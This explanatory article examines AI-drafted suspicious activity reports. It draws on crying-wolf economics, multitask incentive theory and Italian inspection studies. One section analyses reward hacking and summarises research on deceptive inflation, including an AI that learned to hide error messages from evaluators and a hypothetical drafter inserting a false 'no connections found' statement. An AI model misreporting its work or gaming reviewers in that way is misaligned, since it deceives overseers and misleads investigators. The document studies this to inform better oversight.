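# AI-drafted compliance reports: whether they satisfy reviewers or catch wrongdoing

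## Suspicious activity reports, their reviewers and AI drafters

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other financial firm tells the authorities about a transaction or customer it suspects is linked to crime. Most countries require such reports, though some call them suspicious transaction reports or suspicious matter reports. Each country has a financial intelligence unit, a national agency that receives the reports and passes them to investigators. Australia's is AUSTRAC, and the American one is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. American firms' duty to report to FinCEN is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

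The hardest part of a SAR to write is the narrative, the free text in which the bank explains what happened and why it looks suspicious. Banks increasingly use AI drafters, which are language models, or groups of them, that turn the bank's data into a narrative or a case file. A reviewer, such as a compliance officer, an auditor or an automated grader, then approves the draft or sends it back. Approvals are easier to count than criminals caught, so a drafter could be improved until its reports are nearly always approved without exposing any more crime.

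### One case from alert to investigator

The legal trigger is low. Under the federal regulation, printed in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a US bank must file when someone conducts or attempts a transaction through it, the sum reaches $5,000, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to disguise such money;
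- the transaction is a way around the Bank Secrecy Act's own rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank, having examined the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation.

A bank does not have to prove the underlying crime when it reports suspicious activity. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners share, explicitly states that law enforcement is responsible for investigating it.

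FinCEN (2020) divided a bank's work on suspicious activity reports into six stages, which the software vendor Verafin (2020) lists as maintaining a monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning alerts into cases, reviewing the cases, documenting the decision whether to file, and filing.

Pell Street Flooring is a small company in Toledo, Ohio. Its owner, R. Calder, opened a business account in February 2026 and told the bank to expect about $15,000 a month in cheques from local contractors. On 13 April the bank's monitoring software raises an alert about 31 cash deposits in six weeks, each below $10,000. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and splitting cash into smaller sums to avoid that report is an offence known as structuring.

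An analyst opens the alert and sees the rule that fired, the recent transactions and the customer's profile. In April, FinCEN (2026) added a sentence to its filing instructions saying that deposits just under the limit are not enough by themselves for a report. If the analyst closes the alert, nobody will write a narrative, and probably nobody outside the bank will look at the matter again. If Calder is laundering money, the bank will have a missed case, meaning real wrongdoing that it closed without a report or reported without the facts that matter.

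Suppose the analyst passes the alert on. The investigator who takes the case sees more than anyone else in the bank will: account records, identity documents, other customers' accounts, branch video and the open web. The investigator can also ask Calder where the cash comes from. In September 2026 five federal agencies confirmed that banks may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer if they do not reveal a SAR, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). On 28 April the investigator concludes that the activity is suspicious and recommends filing. The bank has 30 days to file, counted from this conclusion rather than from the software's alert. It would have up to 60 days if it could not name a suspect.

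The recommendation goes to an officer or committee with authority to decide whether to file a SAR. They usually work from the investigator's findings, so they judge those findings rather than the bank accounts themselves. The FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment". A decision to close the alert without a SAR is called a no-file decision, and guidance from October 2025 now governs how much of it a bank must document.

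Once an institution decides to file a report, someone writes the narrative. A quality checker then reads it against a checklist and, if there is time, against the case file. The filing system runs a cruder check, rejecting a form if critical fields are blank but accepting it if the box marked "unknown" is ticked instead.

Bank examiners may arrive months later and pull the Calder file as a sample. They can see everything the bank kept, but the FFIEC tells them to concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process, and says they generally should not criticise its interpretation of the facts. They should still expect a complete narrative that thoroughly describes the activity. This is sensible, since suspicion is a matter of judgement and a bank is not a police force. But it makes it much easier for an examiner to fault the Calder narrative for a missing date than for misunderstanding what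 Calder was doing.

Only the last reader, a criminal investigator at an agency such as the FBI or the tax authority, is likely to discover whether the suspicion was right. The investigator can obtain the bank's supporting documents without a subpoena and compare them with other evidence. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, tax investigators want the bank to show them where to begin and do not expect it to have done a full investigation.

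Banks seldom hear what criminal investigators learn from their reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of the reports or on the reports' effect on cases, so FinCEN cannot give banks comprehensive feedback. GAO's earlier audit of the same title (2019) found that some agencies told particular institutions how useful their reports had been, but not regularly or broadly. Even a conscientious agency would struggle to rate how useful each report was, because some start a case, some add a detail to an existing one, and others only help FinCEN spot a trend.

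Calder won't correct the record either. The bank must keep the SAR secret from its subject, so the one person who certainly knows what the cash was for never reads it. In most paperwork, people eventually object to errors about them. Federal law also protects the bank from civil suits over the SAR.

### Form and substance

A narrative should answer six questions. FFIEC explains each of them in its guidance on SAR quality:

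- Who: the suspects, their occupations and businesses.
- What: the instruments used, with the source of the money and its destination.
- When: the period, with individual dates and amounts where possible and not only a total.
- Where: the place, including any foreign country.
- Why: what makes the activity unusual for this customer, compared with similar customers.
- How: the method of operation, described in logical order.

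Long before language models, filers could answer every question without telling the reader anything useful. FinCEN (2003) published a set of good and bad narratives, most of them drawn from real filings. In one of the bad ones, the bank went through the official checklist by letter, from A to L, entering "N.A." wherever it had nothing to add. FinCEN commented that the bank had responded to the checklist but had not explained the suspicious activity. It noted that the bank had left out the dates and amounts of the deposits, whether they were normal for the business, and where the money went.

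A modern drafter would be more fluent. Here is a narrative it might produce for Calder:

> This SAR reports suspected structuring by Pell Street Flooring LLC and its owner, R. Calder, of Toledo, Ohio. Between March 2 and April 10, 2026, the account received 31 cash deposits, each below the $10,000 reporting threshold, totaling $247,300 at 11 branches in four states. Outgoing wires totaling $241,000 followed. The activity has no apparent lawful purpose and is inconsistent with the customer's stated business and with similar businesses in the area. After a thorough review, the bank found no reasonable explanation. The bank will continue to monitor the account and retains all supporting documentation.

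And here is another, from the same file:

> Pell Street Flooring appears to be a funnel account that takes cash deposits from people in several cities and sends the money out to buy phones for export. Calder told the bank to expect checks from Toledo contractors, but none has arrived. Branch video shows at least six other people making the deposits. On March 19, two of them deposited $5,200 in Atlanta and $4,600 in Chicago, 40 minutes apart. Each deposit is wired within a day to Northgate Handsets, a Miami exporter. Three other customers, listed in Part I, receive cash and pay Northgate in the same way, and all four accounts are accessed from one device. The bank will keep the March 19 video until June 17.

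A document has good form if it is complete, fluent and defensible, and good substance if it is true and helps find wrongdoing. The opening narrative does well on form. It touches on all six questions and contains no false statement, and a checker with a list would probably pass it. But it reports the wrong crime, or at least the least important one, and doesn't mention Northgate or the other three accounts. The funnel-account narrative gives an investigator a company, a device, three more suspects and a deadline for collecting the video, though a strict checker might send it back for leaving out the totals.

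A narrative can have both good form and good substance. FinCEN's good examples are orderly and specific, and FinCEN complained in the same guidance that disorganised narratives can make analysis impossible. But a narrative can also have one without the other, and someone with only the draft can judge its form at a glance but needs the case file and some time to judge its substance. The funnel-account narrative is also the riskier one to sign, because it makes a dozen claims that could be wrong.

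### What an AI drafter receives and produces

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly full example of an AI drafting system. Software condenses the raw alert data (transactions, account details, customer identifiers, risk signals) into structured summaries, and a privacy layer masks sensitive details before the data reaches any outside language model. Statistical classifiers rank the likely types of crime. A planning agent then calls specialised agents to examine, for instance, payment speed, country risk or the text of customer messages, while another agent fetches news and sanctions lists. The narrative agent combines all this into a draft. A "compliance validation agent" grades the draft on whether it is coherent and follows regulatory rules, and a human investigator reviews and revises it.

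The drafter works from what earlier steps give it, so it does not investigate as the bank's investigator does. If no step compares the login devices of different customers, the drafter never receives the link between Calder and the other three accounts and cannot report it. The automated grader has a similar limit because it checks the text for coherence and conformity, and a coherent text can describe a transaction that never happened. The agents in this design also attach confidence scores intended to reflect the strength of the evidence. This is a step towards assessing substance, provided the scores track the evidence and not the prose.

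A report's text can fail to match its evidence even without a language model. *KONTOGRAPH*, a system for screening payments in real time, fills a template with the reasons for an alert. Some reasons name particular payments and others concern only an overall indicator, but the developers had used the same template for both. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) reports that the output for the second kind began "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", in a document meant for a regulatory filing. The developers fixed this by giving each kind its own wording. The zero made the mistake easy to spot, but a more fluent drafter might have hidden it.

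Drafting a SAR is separate from deciding to file one. Lawyers at Jenner & Block, writing in Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024), thought AI useful for first drafts but described the decision as still "squarely a task for compliance staff and leadership", with the bank liable whoever made the tool. The two are harder to keep separate in software. *FlowShield* (2026), a system for cryptocurrency, uses a classifier to flag transactions as laundering, then gives descriptions of them to a language model and asks it to summarise the laundering process and pick out the red flags. The output goes to manual review, but the model is never asked whether the transactions are innocent, so a false alarm will reach the reviewer already written up as laundering. A drafter that writes up closed alerts could bias the decision the other way by producing a persuasive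 case for not filing.

### Three routes to favouring form

A proxy reward is a measurable score, such as reviewer approval, used in place of the goal it is meant to track. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy reward without achieving that goal, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. A drafter that wrote the structuring narrative for every case because reviewers approve such narratives would be reward hacking. It could come to do this in three ways.

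A developer can train a model on approval by recording which drafts reviewers accepted and adjusting the model's parameters to make similar drafts more likely. If reviewers mostly respond to completeness and a confident tone, this training strengthens those qualities. Specific claims may even become rarer, since each one gives a reviewer something to query. A reviewer's comment can also improve the next version of a draft without changing the model; it becomes part of training only if the developer stores it and uses it to adjust the parameters.

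People can also select for approval. A vendor tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest approval rate, or a bank compares two products and buys the one whose drafts come back from quality control 4% of the time instead of 12%. Neither choice trains the model, but if approval depends on form, the developers and buyers will end up with a drafter that favours form, perhaps without realising it.

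The remaining route, and the simplest, is through instructions that list only formal requirements. Implexa's *sar-narrative-drafter*, a published set of instructions for an AI drafter, comes close to this. The drafter maps each fact to who, what, when, where, why and how, adds FinCEN's keywords, arranges the text as introduction, body and conclusion, and then checks the draft's quality and looks for weak language. These requests are sensible, and the instructions also cover the alert's triggers and the investigator's steps, but the structuring narrative above would need only light editing to satisfy the formal items. A drafter that stopped there would be following its instructions rather than hacking a reward.

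Training on approval, the model's instructions and the bank's choice of model can produce symptoms that look identical in a finished SAR, but they require different fixes. Only training on approval is learning by the model in the strict sense. A habit acquired that way may survive a new prompt, and removing it would mean changing what the developer rewards. If the instructions are at fault, rewriting them should change the drafts right away. If the bank chooses models by their approval rate, it could replace the model and see the problem return with the next purchase.

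## Why fines, cheap reports and partial checking favour paperwork in theory

Results depend on the bank's choices as well as the drafter's habits, because the bank decides how hard to investigate and how many reports to file. Economic theory suggests that large fines and low drafting costs both push a bank to file too many reports. Related theory predicts that rewarding a report writer, human or machine, for what a reviewer can see will draw effort away from what the reviewer can't.

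### A bank, a government and a fine

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) gave the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement. It models the bank as an informant, not a criminal. Investigating customers costs the bank money, and the bank gains nothing when a launderer goes to prison, so the government uses fines to make it investigate.

Takáts describes a single transaction. The model is easier to follow for a case that has already set off an alert, like Calder's. Events run in this order:

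1. The case is laundering with probability α, and otherwise innocent.
2. The bank decides whether to investigate, at cost m. An investigation produces a signal, which is high if the case looks like laundering and low if it looks innocent. The signal is right with probability δ, which lies between a half and one.
3. A bank that has investigated decides whether to file a report, at cost c.
4. The government sees only whether a report arrived, and decides how much effort to put into the case.
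5. If the government proves laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine F.

In the model, the bank is never fined for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts based this assumption on American practice, where Riggs Bank had paid $25 million and AmSouth $50 million for failing to file reports, while nobody questioned the reports that banks did file.

Suppose α is 0.05 and δ is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). Of 1,000 alerted cases, 50 are laundering. If the bank investigates them all, it gets a high signal for 40 of the 50 laundering cases and 190 of the 950 innocent ones. Of these 230 high-signal cases, 17% are laundering. Of the other 770, ten are laundering, or one in 77.

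If the bank reports only the 230, a reported case is about 13 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one, so the government can focus its effort on the reported cases. With these numbers, Takáts's formulas give 2.8 times as many prosecutions as the government would achieve with no reports.

If the bank reports all 1,000, which Takáts calls "crying wolf", a reported case has a 5% chance of being laundering, which the government already knew before anyone investigated. Prosecutions fall back to their level without any reports, and the work of investigating and writing is wasted.

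### Why a moderate fine works and a large one doesn't

Let f be the expected fine for leaving a laundering case unreported, which is F multiplied by the chance that the government proves the crime. Let p be the share of cases with a high signal, here 0.23. The bank has three options, with these expected costs per case:

- Do nothing: αf.
- Investigate and report only the high signals: m + pc + α(1 − δ)f.
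- Investigate and report everything: m + c.

Reporting selectively beats doing nothing if the fine is large enough to pay for the work:

f ≥ (m + pc) / αδ

To see when selective reporting beats reporting everything, think of the bank holding one low-signal case. It is probably innocent, but there is a 1 in 77 chance that it isn't. Filing costs c and removes an expected fine of f/77, so the bank will leave the case unreported only if f is at most 77c. In general:

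f ≤ (1 − p)c / α(1 − δ)

If an investigation takes three hours of staff time and a report takes two, the expected fine, also measured in staff hours, has to lie between 86.5 and 154. The table gives the bank's cost per case, in hours, for a fine below, inside and above that range.

| Expected fine | Do nothing | Report selectively | Report everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.00 | 4.06 | 5.00 |
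| 120 | 6.00 | 4.66 | 5.00 |
| 180 | 9.00 | 5.26 | 5.00 |

At 60 hours the bank would rather risk the fine than investigate. At 180 it reports everything, since even a small chance of such a fine costs more than two hours of writing. (The table holds the government's effort fixed. In the full model the government adjusts it, and Takáts finds a band of fines below the moderate range in which no pair of fixed strategies is stable.)

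Oddly, this implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful laundering more heavily, so an unreported crime is more likely to be discovered and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. Takáts suggested that the Patriot Act's higher fines, introduced after the attacks of September 2001, could have been a mistake for this reason.

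### When writing becomes too cheap

A moderate fine is possible only if the lower limit on f is no higher than the upper one. Putting the two inequalities together and simplifying gives Takáts's condition for selective reporting:

m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

With α at 0.05 and δ at 0.8, the right-hand side is 2.85c, so an investigation can cost at most 2.85 times as much as a report. This limit exists because the fine must be large enough to make the bank investigate, but once the bank has investigated, only the cost of writing reports stops it from reporting everything. If that cost is too low, any fine large enough to make the bank investigate also makes it report everything.

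Takáts did not discuss AI drafters, so applying the model to them is an inference. It isn't a big leap, though, since the paper does warn that technology will probably make reporting cheaper and could cause crying wolf. Here is the example with and without AI, in hours:

| | Investigation (m) | Writing (c) | Highest m allowed | Expected fines that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 86.5 to 154 |
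| AI writes | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | none |
| AI writes and speeds up investigation | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 27.9 to 38.5 |

When AI only does the writing, selective reporting is never the bank's cheapest choice. The bank switches directly from doing nothing to reporting everything when the expected fine reaches 70 hours.

Cutting the investigation to one hour as well makes selective reporting possible again, but at much lower fines than before, with no overlap between the old and new ranges. A regulator who kept the expected fine at 120 hours, which worked well before AI, would now receive a report on every case, because reporting everything would cost the bank 1.5 hours per case, compared with 2.3 for reporting selectively.

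AI could also make investigations more accurate. If writing a report takes half an hour and investigating still takes three hours, selective reporting becomes possible once δ passes about 0.88. So the model gives more reason to worry about a bank that uses AI only to draft reports than about one that also uses it to compare devices and trace payments.

How close real banks are to the limit depends on whose estimates are right. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large American banks, surveyed 15 of them and found that they spent 21.41 staff hours per SAR filed, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The banks counted all work on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks, including work on cases that ended without a SAR. Counted the same way, the example without AI takes 15 hours per SAR, which is in the same region. But in 2020 FinCEN estimated that reviewing a case takes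 only about 20 minutes, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). If investigations are that short, writing time could fall to seven minutes before the condition failed. The banks' lobby has an interest in a high number, but 20 minutes seems very short for a case like Calder's.

FinCEN also estimated that documenting a decision not to file takes 25 minutes. Takáts assumes that not reporting takes no work, but a bank is deterred by how much more work filing takes than closing the case. If a SAR takes half an hour and a closing note takes 25 minutes, the difference is only five minutes, and even the row with the faster investigation fails the condition. An AI that also wrote the closing notes would increase the difference again.

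### Assumptions that an AI drafter changes

In Takáts's model, the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. A real narrative can also show how strong the suspicion is and what it is based on. If a bank reported all 1,000 cases but its narratives let the government pick out the 230 with a high signal, the government would lose only the time spent reading them, and software could do much of the reading. So an AI drafter that passes on more of what the bank knows could undo the damage done by making reports cheaper to write.

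The funnel-account narrative about Calder would help in this way, but the structuring narrative wouldn't. If a drafter wrote up every case in the style of the structuring narrative, each report would again carry only one bit of information. In the model, the bank has little reason to mind, because a vague report protects it from the fine as well as a precise one does.

Takáts also assumes that a bank can't file unless it has investigated, on the ground that the form asks for detailed information. An AI drafter weakens this assumption, since it can fill in the form from the raw alert data. Suppose a bank could file without investigating, for the cost of writing alone. The same algebra then gives a stricter condition:

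m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1)

In the example, an investigation would have to cost less than 0.57 times as much as a report, and all three rows of the table fail this test, including the one without AI. Banks can't openly skip the investigation today, because quality checkers and examiners expect the case file to contain one. But this safeguard works only to the extent that they can tell an investigation that happened from one that a drafter has merely described.

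The assumption that only missing reports lead to fines is roughly right for the United States. Rusch (2025), in *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, writes that the authorities have imposed penalties in numerous cases over the past two decades for not filing or for filing late. Penalties for lateness encourage banks to hurry but not to be accurate. Takáts concedes that regulators formally punish banks for lacking proper procedures, but argues that they judge the procedures by whether the bank reported what later turned out to be suspicious. If banks are in fact punished for lacking procedures, they can protect themselves with documents about their procedures, which AI also makes easier to produce. However, pressure from regulators needn't produce only bad reports. Gara and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering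 oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian inspections led to more reports and not just to more poor ones.

Takáts's model also leaves out the fees that real banks earn from launderers. In a model by Gao et al. (2022), banks under pressure to make profits report less strictly, which attracts criminals. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, also expect too little reporting. In their model, banks pool estimates of how likely each transaction is to be illicit, but every bank is tempted to understate the risk because the reporting bank bears the cost of compliance while all the banks share the benefit of detection.

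Ni and colleagues would pay banks by a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a bank its best expected score only if it reports the probability of laundering it believes. One such rule charges the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for laundering and 0 for innocence. A bank that believes the probability is 17% expects to pay 0.14 if it reports 17% and 0.67 if it reports 90%. In simulations on synthetic transactions, the scheme reached 87% of the best possible welfare, compared with 56% for compulsory sharing without it. It avoids the problems of both the one-bit report and the one-sided fine, but someone must establish afterwards which transactions were criminal, and banks seldom find out.

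### Lower fines and reporting fees

Takáts proposes lowering the fines, perhaps with a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. If the condition for selective reporting holds, some moderate fine will lead banks to report selectively. If reports have become so easy to write that the condition no longer holds, lowering the fine only moves the bank from reporting everything to doing nothing.

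Takáts's other remedy, a fee for each report, still works in that case because it raises c. If investigation takes three hours and writing takes half an hour, a fee worth just over half an hour of staff time would make selective reporting possible. A fee worth an hour and a half would exactly restore the position before AI, including the range of fines that works. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee is meant to make each bank think before filing, not to raise revenue.

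Takáts defends charging banks a fee for each report by arguing that every additional report makes the others less informative, and that banks ignore this effect when filing is free. Charging a bank for tipping off the police sounds perverse, but a more serious difficulty is that the fee is the same for good and bad reports, so it limits how many a bank files without improving what is in them.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

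Takáts's idea that one incentive can't control two kinds of effort comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper opens with plans to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to find when the critics would be right.

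In their model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks. The worker is willing to do some work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks. Suppose a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care or helpful advice, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable, because any bonus would make the builder put all their attention into finishing on time.

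This result is so extreme because an hour on one task costs the builder exactly as much as an hour on the other. In a more general version, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how the worker's costs change with effort, and their ratio is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces.

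Suppose an analyst's extra hour on making narratives complete is worth 1, an extra hour on the case file is worth 3, and each hour on the narrative takes half an hour away from the file. The expression is then 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5. A bonus for approved narratives would do harm, so the bank should pay a flat salary.

Completing paperwork and detecting wrongdoing can also help each other. An analyst who has to give the date and place of every deposit must open the account records, and may notice that two people deposited cash in Atlanta and Chicago within 40 minutes of each other. Rewarding completeness is then more useful than it seems, which may be part of why checklists have done some good with human analysts. This benefit is less likely with an AI drafter, which can copy all the dates from a table without considering what they mean.

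*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the argument to AI. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluator measures only some of them. The agent acts partly on the evaluator's weights, with share λ, and partly on the true weights, with share 1 − λ. An unmeasured aspect therefore keeps only 1 − λ of its true weight, while every measured aspect keeps a larger fraction, so the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than it ideally would.

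Wang and Huang go too far in presenting this as true of any optimised AI agent. They assume that effort on one aspect of the work never helps with another, which rules out an analyst noticing something suspicious while collecting dates. It is also unclear what an AI drafter's fixed budget would be. An analyst who spends time polishing prose has less time to read the file, but a language model produces polished prose whether or not it has read the file properly. They also compare the agent with an ideal one that has the same budget, so they don't show that an AI drafter would do worse than the analyst it replaces.

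Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, who is paid for results, and the rest to another, whose pay depends less on results. A bank could similarly have an investigator, human or AI, establish the facts without any reward for approval, then have a drafter tuned for approval write them up. This would work only if the drafter could not leave out awkward facts.

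### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Many language models are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that the program predicts they will like. Earlier theory assumed that these people see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when they see only part of it.

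In Lang and colleagues' set-up, the AI sees everything but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator guesses what happened and prefers whichever option seems better on that guess. The training program treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the AI learns to maximise how good its work looks (J_obs) rather than how good it is (J).

An evaluator can go wrong in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which a piece of work looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, again with a minimum of zero. Averaged over everything an AI does,

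J_obs − J = overestimation error − underestimation error

Now compare the AI that would truly be best with the AI that looks best, and suppose that neither is best on both counts. The AI that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, and that can happen only if the overestimation error is higher, the underestimation error is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues give each possibility a name:

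- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the AI's work more, and the work looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the AI's work less, but the work has become worse.

The theorem states that the AI that looks best must show at least one of these. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

Suppose the drafter in Calder's case requests a comparison of login devices and the software fails. A draft that includes this failure is worth 5 to the criminal investigator and also looks like a 5 to the bank's reviewer. A draft with the false statement that "a review of related accounts found no connections" is worth only 3, because it steers the investigator away from the other accounts, but it looks like a 7 to the reviewer. Training on approval favours the false statement and raises the overestimation error from 0 to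 4, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

As an example of overjustification, suppose the comparison succeeded and the drafter found the three linked accounts. A short narrative that opens with them is worth 8, but the reviewer can't see how much checking was done and values it at 5. A long narrative lists all 31 deposits and every search that found nothing, and mentions Northgate on page four. It is worth 6, and the reviewer correctly values it at 6. Training therefore favours the long version, and the investigator gets a report worth 6 instead of 8. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

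They also built two small simulations in which an AI installs software and a simulated evaluator reads the log. In the first, the AI could hide error messages. It learned to do so if the evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of a log with no messages, and it switched to an honest installation at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In the second, a successful installation left no message unless the AI turned on long, tedious logging, which it did if the evaluator was too suspicious of a log with no messages. A bank that tells its reviewers to distrust gaps in a narrative may therefore get fewer hidden failures and more padding.

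The theorem is a limited guide to SARs because it describes an AI trained to perfection on unlimited comparisons. It doesn't show how large the distortion would be in practice, which would have to be measured in experiments on trained models. It also assumes that the AI knows everything relevant. A drafter doesn't know whether Calder is guilty, so it can't conceal that from a reviewer, though it can mislead the reviewer about the case file and the searches. The argument also applies beyond RLHF, since the arithmetic is the same for a bank that chooses its drafter by approval rate.

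Lang and colleagues tried telling the training program what the evaluator could and couldn't see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test runs where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they put one of the three down to luck. The method requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and in some situations the evaluator's choices don't provide enough information to work out what the evaluator wants. They also mention mixing many quick judgements based on a partial view with a few slower ones based on a full view. In a bank, the slower kind would mean reopening the case file and repeating the searches. That would expose the false statement about related accounts, but it wouldn't establish whether Calder was laundering money.

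## Whether fines and inspections make banks file defensive reports

Defensive filing means filing a SAR mainly to avoid blame for not filing one. Takáts's model predicts that large fines will cause it. A bank's motives don't appear in its filing records, so researchers look for effects on the reports themselves. If pressure makes banks report cases they don't find suspicious, the number of reports should rise and the share worth reading should fall. Most of the data come from before banks used AI to draft reports.

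### Italian banks before and after an inspection

The best test comes from Italy. Gara and colleagues, who work for the central bank that carries out many of the inspections, had records on 736 banks for 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them in those two years. They took action against the bank after 192 of the inspections, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

Inspected banks filed over three times as many reports as uninspected banks, but they also tended to be larger, so a simple comparison would mislead. Gara and colleagues instead measured how each inspected bank's filings changed between the quarter before the inspection and the quarter after it. They then subtracted the change over the same period at uninspected banks, giving more weight to those that resembled the inspected banks in size, region, transactions and past reporting. This method, called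 difference-in-differences, works if filings in the two groups would have changed similarly without the inspections, as they had over the preceding year.

An inspection led a bank to file about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an increase of 18%, and made it 8 percentage points more likely to file any report. Most of the effect came from inspections that ended in action against the bank. When supervisors took no action, the rise was 1.2 reports and could have been chance.

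Gara and colleagues measured report quality in two ways. A bank marks each report from 1 to 5 for how risky it thinks the case is. The Italian financial intelligence unit then gives its own mark from 0 to 5, combining an algorithm's score with an analyst's judgement. The researchers counted marks of 3 and above as high.

| Effect of an inspection, per quarter | Marked by the intelligence unit | Marked by the bank |
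|---|---|---|
| Extra low-rated reports | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Extra high-rated reports | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Change in the share rated high | +3 points (could be chance) | +7 points |

The intelligence unit rated the extra reports about as highly as the old ones. If all the extra reports had been low-rated, a bank with an even split would have seen its share of high-rated reports fall from 50% to about 42%. The margin of error, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a fall of roughly 2 points to a rise of 9, which rules out a drop that large. A bank that only lowers its threshold for filing reports weaker cases than before, so a steady share suggests that at least some banks looked harder and found new cases.

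The banks' own risk ratings are harder to interpret. After an inspection, banks rated more of their reports as high-risk, but the intelligence unit saw no clear improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either sincerely believed they were catching riskier transactions or wanted to give that impression. In the second case, the reports would have improved in form but not in substance. The data can't show which explanation is right.

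The result has other limits. The intelligence unit's rating is a judgement of risk, not a record of what an investigation found. The main comparison covers only the first quarter after an inspection, and the study had too little data to separate fines from reprimands. In the raw averages, the share of these banks' reports that were rated high fell from 55% before an inspection to 47% afterwards. The regression deserves more trust, because a few very large filers dominate those averages and national trends affect them, but it would be rash to conclude that quality held up at every bank.

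### A change of rules across Italy

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) concluded that Italian bankers are likely to "cry wolf". They studied a change of rules rather than inspections. In 2009 Italy moved from a rule-based system, in which banks reported whatever matched a standard set of criteria, to a risk-based one, in which banks judge how suspicious a transaction is.

In the study's model, a bank reports a transaction if the evidence against it exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold means reporting more innocent customers and missing fewer launderers. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues argue that banks lowered it between 2009 and 2012 because the authorities punished them severely for missing a case but not for reporting too many.

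Nobody can observe a bank's threshold for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), so the study estimated it for each Italian province from the number of SARs relative to recorded crimes such as drug trafficking, fraud and usury. More SARs per crime counted as a lower threshold. This assumes much of what the study is meant to show, since SARs per recorded crime would also rise if banks got better at spotting laundering or if more crime went unrecorded.

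The more direct evidence is the share of analysed reports that the intelligence unit dismissed. It rose in 2009 and 2010, as the crying-wolf story predicts, but then fell considerably. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to a new computer system at the unit rather than to better reports. They may be right, but then the dismissal rate depends on how the unit works as well as on what banks send it. That makes the earlier rise weaker evidence too, because the unit was struggling with a growing backlog at the time. The researchers had no data on missed cases and relied on the model to infer that these had become rarer.

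The two Italian studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Gara and colleagues measured how an inspection affects one bank compared with other banks under the same rules. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues asked whether a change of rules had affected all the banks at once. A whole country's banks could report too much even if inspections made none of them worse, and about half of the reports from uninspected banks in Gara and colleagues' data got a low mark. The inspection study provides much stronger evidence on cause and effect because it has a comparison group.

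Neither study compares banks that faced larger fines with banks that faced smaller ones, so neither tests Takáts's main prediction. Takáts expects moderate pressure to produce useful reports and only excessive pressure to produce useless ones. Gara and colleagues present their Italian result as reassurance about crying wolf, but it is also consistent with Takáts's model if Italian penalties were moderate.

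### The United States and the Netherlands

Some countries punish banks more harshly than others, so comparing countries might show more about the effect of fines. In *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* (2009), which Gara and colleagues discuss, Unger and van Waarden compared the United States with the Netherlands after both had moved to risk-based reporting. American banks filed more reports that were no more informative than before, while Dutch banks filed fewer and better ones.

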